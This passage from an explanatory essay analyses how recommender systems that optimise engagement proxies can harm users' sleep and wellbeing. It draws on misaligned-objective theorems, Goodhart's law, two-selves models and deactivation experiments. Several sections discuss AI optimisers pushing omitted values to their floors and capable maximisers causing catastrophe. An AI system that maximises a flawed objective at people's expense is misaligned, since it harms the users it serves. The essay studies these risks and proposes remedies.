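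The argument against narrow recommenders therefore also has to assume that the customer's balancing fails or that something bypasses it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) similarly argues that if users' choices reveal what is good for them, maximising engagement also maximises their utility, but that otherwise engagement can rise while utility falls. Which case applies to a given platform is an empirical question.

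Balancing can go wrong because people decide badly, as a tired viewer might at 1 a.m., or because they never make a decision at all. Buying another loaf means going back to the shop and paying again, whereas a feed can start another video automatically. This is only a difference of degree, since novelists write cliffhangers and shops offer credit to customers who have run out of money.

Bookshop customers pick their own books, but someone who sensibly limits themselves to an hour of videos may let the feed choose what they watch. If it picks a thriller, they can keep to the hour and still sleep badly. They could learn to avoid thrillers at night, but only if they work out that the thriller kept them awake.

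## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

If users don't balance sleep against their use of a recommender that ignores it, they might lose ten minutes of sleep a night or most of the night. In the mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), whatever the objective omits ends up as low as it can go, provided that every improvement draws on a shared budget and the software keeps optimising until it converges.

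### A budget and some floors

The model describes the world by *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, each of which one person values. The person's utility, *U*(*s*), rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, represents limited resources such as time, attention or space on the screen. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute *s*ᵢ has a minimum value, *b*ᵢ.

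A designer then gives the software an objective that rises with only *J* of the *L* attributes. The software gradually changes the world, by any route, until the objective is as high as it can get.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state *s*\*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the objective, and the software could use them to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would then be higher than at *s*\*, so *s*\* could not have been the maximum.

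In the earlier example of a four-hour evening, the floor for rest is zero hours, so a system that maximised only the video term would end with four hours of video and no rest. With the better videos, that evening is worth 5.00, compared with 7.81 at the best split. But the theorem doesn't show that the end state is always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted attribute might matter so little that the person would gladly trade it away.

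### Better, then worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

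Suppose all the floors are zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or quality and a lot of diversity and wellbeing. That state is worth 16, and the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), is worth 20. The table shows one route the software could take, in which revenue and quality rise together while diversity and wellbeing fall together.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Objective | Utility |
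|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trade-offs are worthwhile, since cutting diversity and wellbeing by 0.6 each allows revenue and quality to rise by two points each. By the last row, giving up the final two points of diversity and wellbeing adds only 0.14 to the objective. The objective rises with every row of the table, so a company that tracked only the objective would not see that utility had peaked at 20.

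Whether the software helps also depends on the starting point. A badly run service at (1, 1, 1, 1), worth 4, would end at the same 14.1, which is a large improvement. And if the designer could add diversity to the objective, the software would move the service from (1, 1, 7, 7) to about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). That is worth 17.3, more than at the start, even though community wellbeing is still zero.

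### How bad can it get?

Floors of zero limit the damage in this example. Theorem 2 covers cases where the floors are lower. Pick any level of utility *u*, however dismal. Under a certain condition, if an omitted attribute is able to fall far enough, optimisation will eventually push utility down to *u* or below. The condition is that for every *u*, the set

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

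is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every *u*, every continuous objective that rises with each attribute it includes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that a floor *b*ₖ below *B* leads to utility of *u* or less in the long run.

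The recommender example can't show this because squares grow on both sides of zero, so pushing wellbeing below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a smaller example that can. Utility is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the software maximises *x* alone. If the floor for *y* is zero, the software ends at *x* ≈ 4.25, and utility is also about 4.25. If the floor is −10, *x* reaches only 4.32 and utility falls to about −5.7. The software lowers *y* by ten points to raise *x* by 0.07, and it would lower *y* further if the floor allowed.

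Sometimes utility keeps rising however much we give up of something the objective leaves out. In another of Neth's examples, utility is *x* + 2*y*, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the objective is *y*. Each unit of *x* given up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so maximising *y* alone also maximises utility. The compactness condition fails in this case, as expected.

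Neth nevertheless thinks compactness is the wrong test. It guarantees harm only when floors are low enough. With a floor of zero in the 2ˣ + 2ʸ example, someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends slightly better off at 4.25. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although people can still lose a great deal when there is such a limit. Neth instead proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, full optimisation must then leave the person worse off than at the start.

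Actual Balance is easier to apply to a real person. Someone who sleeps seven hours a night would be worse off with no sleep, however good the videos were. But harm can occur without Actual Balance. The state (1, 1, 7, 7) doesn't satisfy it, because its utility is 16 and a state with no community wellbeing can be worth 17.3. Optimising revenue and quality still lowers utility from 16 to 14.1, because it removes diversity and wellbeing together.

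### Paying people for the part that is easy to measure

Economists had already studied this problem in the design of wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on what the tests covered. A bigger reward increases effort in a job with only one task, but in a job with several it also affects how workers divide their effort among them.

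In the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost *c*(*t*₁, *t*₂). If the worker does some of both, the best commission on the measured task is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*c*₁₂/*c*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*c*₁₁ − *c*₁₂²/*c*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, and the subscripts on *c* mark second derivatives of the cost. The denominator lowers the commission when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*). The numerator is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 and there is no noise. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best commission is 0.5. If it instead leads to an extra half unit of unmeasured work, because the tasks help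 each other, the best commission is 1.5.

When only part of a job is easy to measure, the best bonus for that part is sometimes zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care and courtesy are not. They assume that the job is worthless without some care, that the contractor can switch effort freely between speed and care, and that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the contractor's effort away from care, so a fixed fee is better even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This gives the theory some support, although it doesn't rule out other explanations.

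For recommender systems, the result applies most directly to the staff. An engineering team with a six-month target for watch time has limited working hours, and it will spend fewer of them on quality if only watch time counts towards the target. Weaker incentives can work for people, since a contractor on a fixed fee still takes some care, but they don't work for a ranking formula. Halving every weight leaves the videos in the same order, and setting every weight to zero leaves no basis for ranking them. To reduce the pressure on omitted attributes, the company has to give weight to something else, restrict what the system may do, or stop tuning sooner.

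### Goodhart's law

Both models help explain Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In both models, the measure stops being a good one because resources move away from whatever it leaves out.

A measure can also go wrong without any shared budget. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as the true goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + ξ. Choosing the item with the highest *M* favours good items, but also items with large positive errors. If *G* and ξ are independent and have the same normal distribution, an item that scores 10 points above average on *M* is on average only 5 points above average on *G*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because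 the measure overstates how good the item is but higher scores still indicate better items on average.

If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the law becomes strong, meaning that among the top-scoring items, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Watch time could plausibly have such errors. For example, a system that counted raw minutes would give a very high score to a video that played for seven hours after the viewer fell asleep.

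### Do the assumptions hold?

The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rules out the possibility that the attributes help one another. A rested viewer may enjoy videos more, and a varied feed may prevent boredom. Lowering the omitted attribute would then also lower the objective, and the swap in the proof of Theorem 1 would no longer work. Suppose a viewer would watch one version of a feed for two hours a night all year, a total of 730 hours. With another version, the viewer would watch three hours a night but get worn out and quit after six months, for a total of about 550. A company that maximised hours over the year would choose the first version. This protects sleep only as far as sleep affects viewing, and only if the company looks at the whole year. A two-week test would favour the second version.

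Users can also leave, which gives the company a reason to limit their losses. Suppose enjoyment replaces ad revenue in the four-attribute example, so that users themselves value all four attributes, and they quit when their total falls below 15. If the company needs to keep them, the software stops at about (7.06, 7.06, 0.44, 0.44), which leaves users with 15, down from the 16 they started with. A better rival service would raise the total at which they leave. But people leave only over losses that they notice and blame on the app, and poor sleep has many other possible causes.

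Optimisation is also never complete, which may matter most in practice. In the table, utility is still 16 when the objective reaches 14, or 99% of its maximum. A system that stopped before that point would leave people at least as well off as at the start. The figures would differ under other constraints, and a company that can't measure utility won't know where to stop.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about far more capable AI systems. It compares an AI that maximises a fixed objective with one that acts without knowledge of its surroundings, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable maximiser does worse than this baseline unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. The designer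 would need to identify a good outcome and a huge number of alternatives, in case the first choices are unattainable.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on that information, however tight, there is some objective that beats the baseline if the AI optimises it only gently. Their argument for catastrophe rests on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. A feed that can only reorder existing videos is also far less capable than the systems they have in mind. But their finding that a flawed objective can still be useful when optimised moderately carries over to such a feed.

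### When the objective includes everything

Adding the missing attributes isn't always enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that rise with every attribute the person values but trade them off at the wrong rates. They show how to construct such an objective with its maximum at any chosen state on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the person would hate one of those states, some objective that includes everything they value still has its maximum there. Their example is a restaurant AI whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices satisfaction completely.

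The size of the error in the objective's weights matters a lot. In the four-attribute recommender example, suppose the objective is a weighted sum that gives revenue and quality a weight of 10 each, and diversity and wellbeing a weight of 1 each. The software ends near (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where utility is 15.5, lower than at the start even though the objective includes all four attributes. With weights of 2 and 1 instead, utility ends at 19.0, close to the best possible. At a ratio of 7 to 1, utility ends where it started. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives of this kind exist, but they say clearly that they haven't shown how likely a designer is to end up with one.

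Even a small error in an objective can keep a system from its goal if the error rewards a step on the way there. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal with a large reward, followed by a long stretch with no reward. If the objective gives even a twentieth as much reward for staying at an intermediate step, the agent gets more on average by staying there and never reaching the goal. A dating app that counted each evening of browsing as a small success would have a similar problem, because couples who meet stop browsing.

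### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to avoid the loss. One is to limit the software's impact, so that every omitted attribute stays where it was. If the objective also values the remaining attributes correctly, any rise in the objective is an equal rise in utility. This is safe but can achieve very little. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and wellbeing use 98 of the 100 units in the budget, so revenue and quality can't improve while those two stay at 7. But from (1, 1, 5, 5), which has a utility of 12, the software could reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant.

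The other remedy is to update the objective as conditions change. It relies on a quantity they call sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility an attribute adds per unit of resources:

sensitivity of *s*ᵢ = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the recommender example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing, so the designer was right to begin with revenue and quality. All four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point utility is more sensitive to diversity and wellbeing. An objective containing the most sensitive attributes is sure to raise utility for small changes, as long as the software doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

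Combining the remedies works better than either alone. At each step, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the software holds the others constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first adjust wellbeing and revenue until both are 5, raising utility to 18. It could then do the same with diversity and quality, raising utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best state when utility has diminishing returns and the constraint is convex.

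But the first of those steps requires an objective that includes community wellbeing, which the designer left out because it was too hard to measure. Neth makes the same objection more generally, arguing that a designer who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would have little need for a proxy. Neth suggests a less demanding approach, in which the designer keeps optimising as long as things seem to be improving overall, stops when they get worse, and then looks for a better objective.

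This requires knowing only whether utility is going up or down, but it can't guarantee a gain, because the first step might be harmful. Even the direction can be hard to tell, because effects arrive late, other events also affect people's wellbeing, and detecting small changes in it takes very large surveys.

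## Can users' own choices supply the missing information?

A viewer who wants to sleep can close the app. If people weigh the next clip well against everything the objective leaves out, the time at which they stop watching already reflects the value of those other things. In the four-hour evening described earlier, for example, such a viewer with the better videos would stop after 1.64 hours. A company that records stopping times would then learn something about the value of rest without measuring anyone's sleep.

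This argument assumes that people choose what they prefer, so their choices show their preferences. Economists call this revealed preference. If the assumption holds, a new ranking formula that keeps people watching for longer must have made watching better compared with whatever else they could have been doing.

The argument has force because viewers know far more about their own evenings than any company could collect, but it fails when people do things they would rather not do. *Recommendation and Temptation* cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, whose customers did not watch films in the order they had queued them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped the host would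 take the bowl away.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Their model gives each viewer two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead, while the impulsive self only reacts to the item that has just finished. Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
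- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the viewer carries on to the next one without making a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- *W* is the value of outside time, meaning what the viewer would gain by spending the time that one item takes on something else.

The reflective self wants a first item, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Each is worth *v* but uses up time worth *W*. After that, the reflective self gains nothing from further items, but the viewer keeps watching for as long as each one appeals to the impulsive self. This adds *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*), unwanted items, and each of them costs *W*. Therefore

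expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all of this and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. The table uses *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8.

| Session | *p* | *W* | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early evening, no moreish videos | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Early evening, some moreish videos | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
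| Early evening, mostly moreish videos | 5/6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 a.m., some moreish videos | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |

Sleep, relationships and work enter the model only through *W*. When the viewer has to be up at half past six, time at 1 a.m. is more valuable, so *W* might rise from 1 to 1.5. The viewer still watches six videos on average, and the company sees the same session, but the viewer gains 1 from it instead of 4.

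The sessions match exactly because the model makes a simplification, treating the reflective self as either fully interested or completely finished, so a higher *W* doesn't make it stop sooner. Kleinberg and colleagues also work out a version in which interest fades gradually. If the first item is worth 2 and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before, a viewer with no impulsive self watches seven items when *W* is 1 and three when it is 1.5. In that version, stopping times do carry information about sleep, as defenders of revealed preference would expect. But the impulsive self adds the same number of items on average whatever *W* is, and the time spent on them is a greater loss when time is more valuable.

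### When longer sessions are good news

Suppose a company doubles the average session in the first row of the table, from five items to ten. If it did this by making videos that hold the viewer's interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, utility would also double, from 5 to 10. If it instead raised *p* from 0 to 5/6, utility would fall from 5 to 0. A launch test that measured session length would give the same result for both changes.

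Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two kinds of content to salad and junk food. Many real changes would mix the two, since a gripping video may be more enjoyable and also make people want to watch another. If *v* is 2 + *p* rather than fixed at 2, utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.90 and the average session is 14.5 items long. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until *p* reaches 0.55.

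Engagement can mislead even when the viewer has no impulsive self. Someone learning to fix a tap might watch a padded series of videos because the answer is spread across all of them. If *q* rises to 0.9 but *v* falls to 1.4, the viewer watches ten items instead of five and gains 4 instead of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content, it is either more moreish or, as here, holds people longer with items of lower value.

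They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if *p* is never above 0.05 and *v* is always within 0.05 of 2, a company that maximised session length would leave the viewer at most about 0.6 worse off, assuming a session with the best content averages five items. But the company can't check these conditions from session lengths alone, because *p*, *q* and *v* don't appear in its data.

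The model could also explain why some heavy users suddenly delete an app. As *p* rises towards 5/6, sessions lengthen steadily from five items to ten. If *p* rises any further, expected utility becomes negative and the viewer stops opening the app. A company that raised *p* a little at a time would see an improvement in every test until the viewer left. The people with the most valuable alternatives would leave first. If *W* were 1.5, for example, the viewer would leave once *p* passed 0.625, when sessions averaged 6.7 items.

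### Choosing limits in advance

How much the model matters depends on how much of people's daily use the impulsive self controls. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated this in *Digital Addiction* (2021), using an experiment on about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. These took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override them on the spot.

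Few people would set such limits if their behaviour already matched their considered preferences. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones strict enough to constrain their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

In a separate randomised treatment, Allcott and colleagues offered people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests using these apps is partly a habit. Using an economic model that combined the results of both treatments, they attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems.

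The 48-minute figure is less certain than the 22-minute figure because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys had guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal. On the other hand, weighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated effect.

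People also differed widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, so revealed preference may be roughly right for them.

People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them than without them. According to the brief, American social media users lose roughly $20 billion a year to self-control problems, while the estimates it cites put the value they get from a single platform at between $50 billion and over $300 billion. The two-selves model allows for this too. If 31% of the items in a session were unwanted, the viewer in the table would watch about 7.2 items and still gain 2.8 in the early evening. At 1 a.m.,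 with *W* at 1.5, the same session would be worth about −0.9.

The reflective self in the model would foresee that loss and leave the phone alone. People in the experiment forecast their use quite well, with the control group underestimating it by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. But they were forecasting their average use over three weeks. Someone can predict that average well and still open the app out of habit on a night when sleep matters more than usual.

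### What people say they want to see

If the impulsive self influences what people click on, a system trained on clicks should show them some things they don't want. Lerman argues that this problem is inherent in training a model to predict behaviour, because the model will best learn quick emotional reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. The argument is theoretical, but an audit of Twitter partly tests it.

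For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

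Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one.

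This supports the two-selves account for politics, but slightly favours revealed preference for tweets in general. It also provides little information about *W*, because a person might want to see all 30 tweets and still not want to spend half an hour reading them at 1 a.m. Asking about individual items can correct a system that treats anger as interest, but the answers still concern only the items shown.

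### Staying because everyone else is there

Even people with perfect self-control can use something they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine whether they received a real offer. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users $47.

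The researchers then asked students about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. They said they would do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. The average TikTok user was now willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

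The difference between these answers measures how much users lose by being left out. A TikTok user is $55 better off staying on the platform than being the only one to leave, but $24 worse off than if nobody used it. Being the only one to leave is therefore $79 worse than a month in which nobody uses TikTok. For Instagram, the figure is $53.

In the two-selves model, other people's use of the app lowers *W*. Suppose the time it takes to watch one video is worth 2.5 when spent with friends, but only 1 if the friends are all on their phones. If they are, an app worth 2 for the same time is the better choice, and a company would correctly conclude that the student prefers it to the alternative. But the alternative is poor because of the app, and all the friends would have been better off spending the evening together without their phones. The surplus estimates that Allcott and colleagues cite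 are open to the same objection, because such studies usually take other people's use as given.

The students may not represent users in general. Of those who began the surveys, 57% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike a platform may have been more willing to join. Many students also doubted that the mass deactivation would go ahead, although those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the platforms. When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, students wanted to keep the apps even if everyone else lost theirs, so the method doesn't produce negative values for every product.

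When asked a simpler question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). The TikTok figure is far below the 60% who were willing to pay for a mass deactivation, so the estimate of how many people feel trapped depends on how they are asked. Users who stayed on platforms they wished away most often gave fear of missing out as the reason.

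### One more item on the menu

*Recommendation and Temptation*, presented at a 2025 conference on recommender systems, shows how an extra recommendation can do more harm than revealed preference implies. Under revealed preference, the harm is small because anyone who doesn't want the recommendation can ignore it. The paper's model scores every option on enrichment, which is what the user really wants to get out of it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two scores. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of one quarter and temptation has a weight of three quarters.

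| Option at 1 a.m. | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Sleep | 7 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |

Recommending just the documentary, the most enriching item, works here only because the viewer ignores it, goes to sleep and gets 7. If the app also recommends the celebrity quarrel, the viewer watches that and gets 2.

The best policy in this model is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will do something else instead. When the alternative is worse than anything on the platform, such as online gambling, this can mean recommending a fairly tempting video. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the policy beat recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. Because the artificial users behaved exactly as the model assumes,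 this is better evidence that the method is consistent with its assumptions than that it would work on real people. A second test used real film ratings but had to simulate the clicks. The company must also know how enriching users' alternatives are on average, which the paper suggests measuring with short surveys.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply similar reasoning to outings. Their recommender suggests a restaurant only if the expected enjoyment minus the cost of the journey is likely enough to be positive. Under a second rule, it suggests a place only if the user can expect to lose little by choosing it over the best available option. If nothing qualifies, the system can withhold a suggestion. Travel is easier to handle than late-night video, though, because a map service can estimate how long a drive will take, while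 a video app has no comparable estimate of what an hour's sleep is worth to someone tonight.

### Does the reflective self know best?

Regret can be as misleading as clicks. Someone who never opens an app never regrets using it, so a company could minimise regret by driving everyone away. In the earlier example where moreish videos were also more enjoyable, the viewer was best off with about 1.2 unwanted items per session. Removing them would have eliminated the regret but reduced utility from 6.5 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using regret to estimate how moreish the content is, instead of trying to minimise regret.

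People can also be wrong about what they regret. They may blame the videos for a bad night that had another cause, or feel guilty about an hour that did them good, thinking they should have spent it reading. Habits aren't always bad either. Allcott and colleagues note that when past use leads people to use something more, this can reflect learning.

A deeper objection is that the reflective self has no automatic authority over the impulsive one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, but their mathematics doesn't require this. The self that decides at noon to go to bed early doesn't feel the loneliness that might make a funny clip worth watching at 1 a.m. A hedonist would count the pleasure of the clip whichever self wanted it. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD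 and returned it unwatched four months later. The paper treats this as temptation winning over enrichment, but it could equally show that people's plans describe who they would like to be more than what they would enjoy.

Ranking by considered preferences can also have unattractive effects. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The re-ranking drew on only about 20 tweets per person, so a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents.

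None of this makes clicks better evidence than time limits. People in the *Digital Addiction* experiment chose their limits in advance, paid to keep them and stuck to them for weeks, so anyone who relies on revealed preference has to count those choices too. The limits are good evidence that someone wants to spend less time on an app, but they don't show whether the 22 minutes went to sleep, a partner or another screen.

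## How large are the effects on sleep, relationships and wellbeing?

Some experiments on social media and wellbeing take a platform away, some limit how long people use it, and some change how it orders posts. Only the last kind directly tests a recommender's objective. A feed with a poor objective may still be better than no feed, and a platform could make people unhappy by showing them their friends' holiday photos, whatever the order.

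In most of the large experiments that measured wellbeing, people stopped using a platform. The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive effect means people felt better after the change.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment in which 2,743 American Facebook users said how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 1,670 named a price below $102. The researchers paid a random selection of this group $102 to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest of the group.

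A larger team, including staff from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a similar experiment before the 2020 presidential election, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week, so everyone had some experience of leaving.

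| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | About 1,670 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 |
| Daily use given up | 60 minutes | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Where the time went | Offline activities, by people's own account | About three-quarters to other apps | All to other apps |
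| Improvement in wellbeing (2018) or mood (2020) | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

People who left Facebook in 2018 said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. In the 2020 experiment, roughly a quarter of participants let software record their phone use, so the researchers could measure it directly. Leaving Facebook reduced these participants' total time on apps by only 9 minutes a day, and leaving Instagram had no clear effect on it. If people replace 20 minutes of Instagram with 20 minutes of TikTok and YouTube, the experiment can show whether Instagram is worse than those apps, but it can't show whether Instagram is worse than sleep.

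The improvements are small. A gain of 0.060 moves a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. The average psychological intervention achieves 0.27, according to a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues cite. The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

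Participants' own judgements were mixed. In 2018, about 80% of those who left Facebook agreed that leaving had been good for them, and several weeks after the experiment they were using its app 22% less than the control group. But the median user had wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and doing so lowered the amount people wanted for another four weeks by at most 14%. Leaving also reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.19 standard deviations, about twice the size of the gain in wellbeing, which a survey of mood would not detect. A hedonist might not count this as a loss, but on many objective-list theories knowledge is good in itself.

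Both experiments excluded people who wanted a lot of money to leave, and who presumably valued the platforms most. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the experiment. The results are therefore a better guide for someone already thinking of leaving than for users in general.

### Blocking the internet on phones

A more drastic trial found larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) followed 467 people for a month and used an app to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online with a laptop or tablet. They spent more time exercising, being in nature and socialising in person, according to MD Psych Foundation's *Blocking internet on mobile devices for two weeks improves subjective well being*. They did more offline than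 the people who left Instagram, possibly because the block also removed all the competing apps on their phones.

Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes, which were wellbeing, mental health and attention. News reports repeated this figure more than any other, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the block had no effect and each person's three scores were independently equally likely to rise or fall, 87.5% of people would still improve on at least one.

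The result for depression is more informative. Castelo and colleagues report an effect of 0.56, which they describe as larger than the average effect of antidepressants. This isn't directly comparable with the effects from the Facebook experiments, because it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, whereas the Facebook effects use the standard deviation of people's scores. Multiplying 0.56 by √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after, converts it to the scale used for the Facebook experiments. If *r* were 0.8, it would become 0.35.

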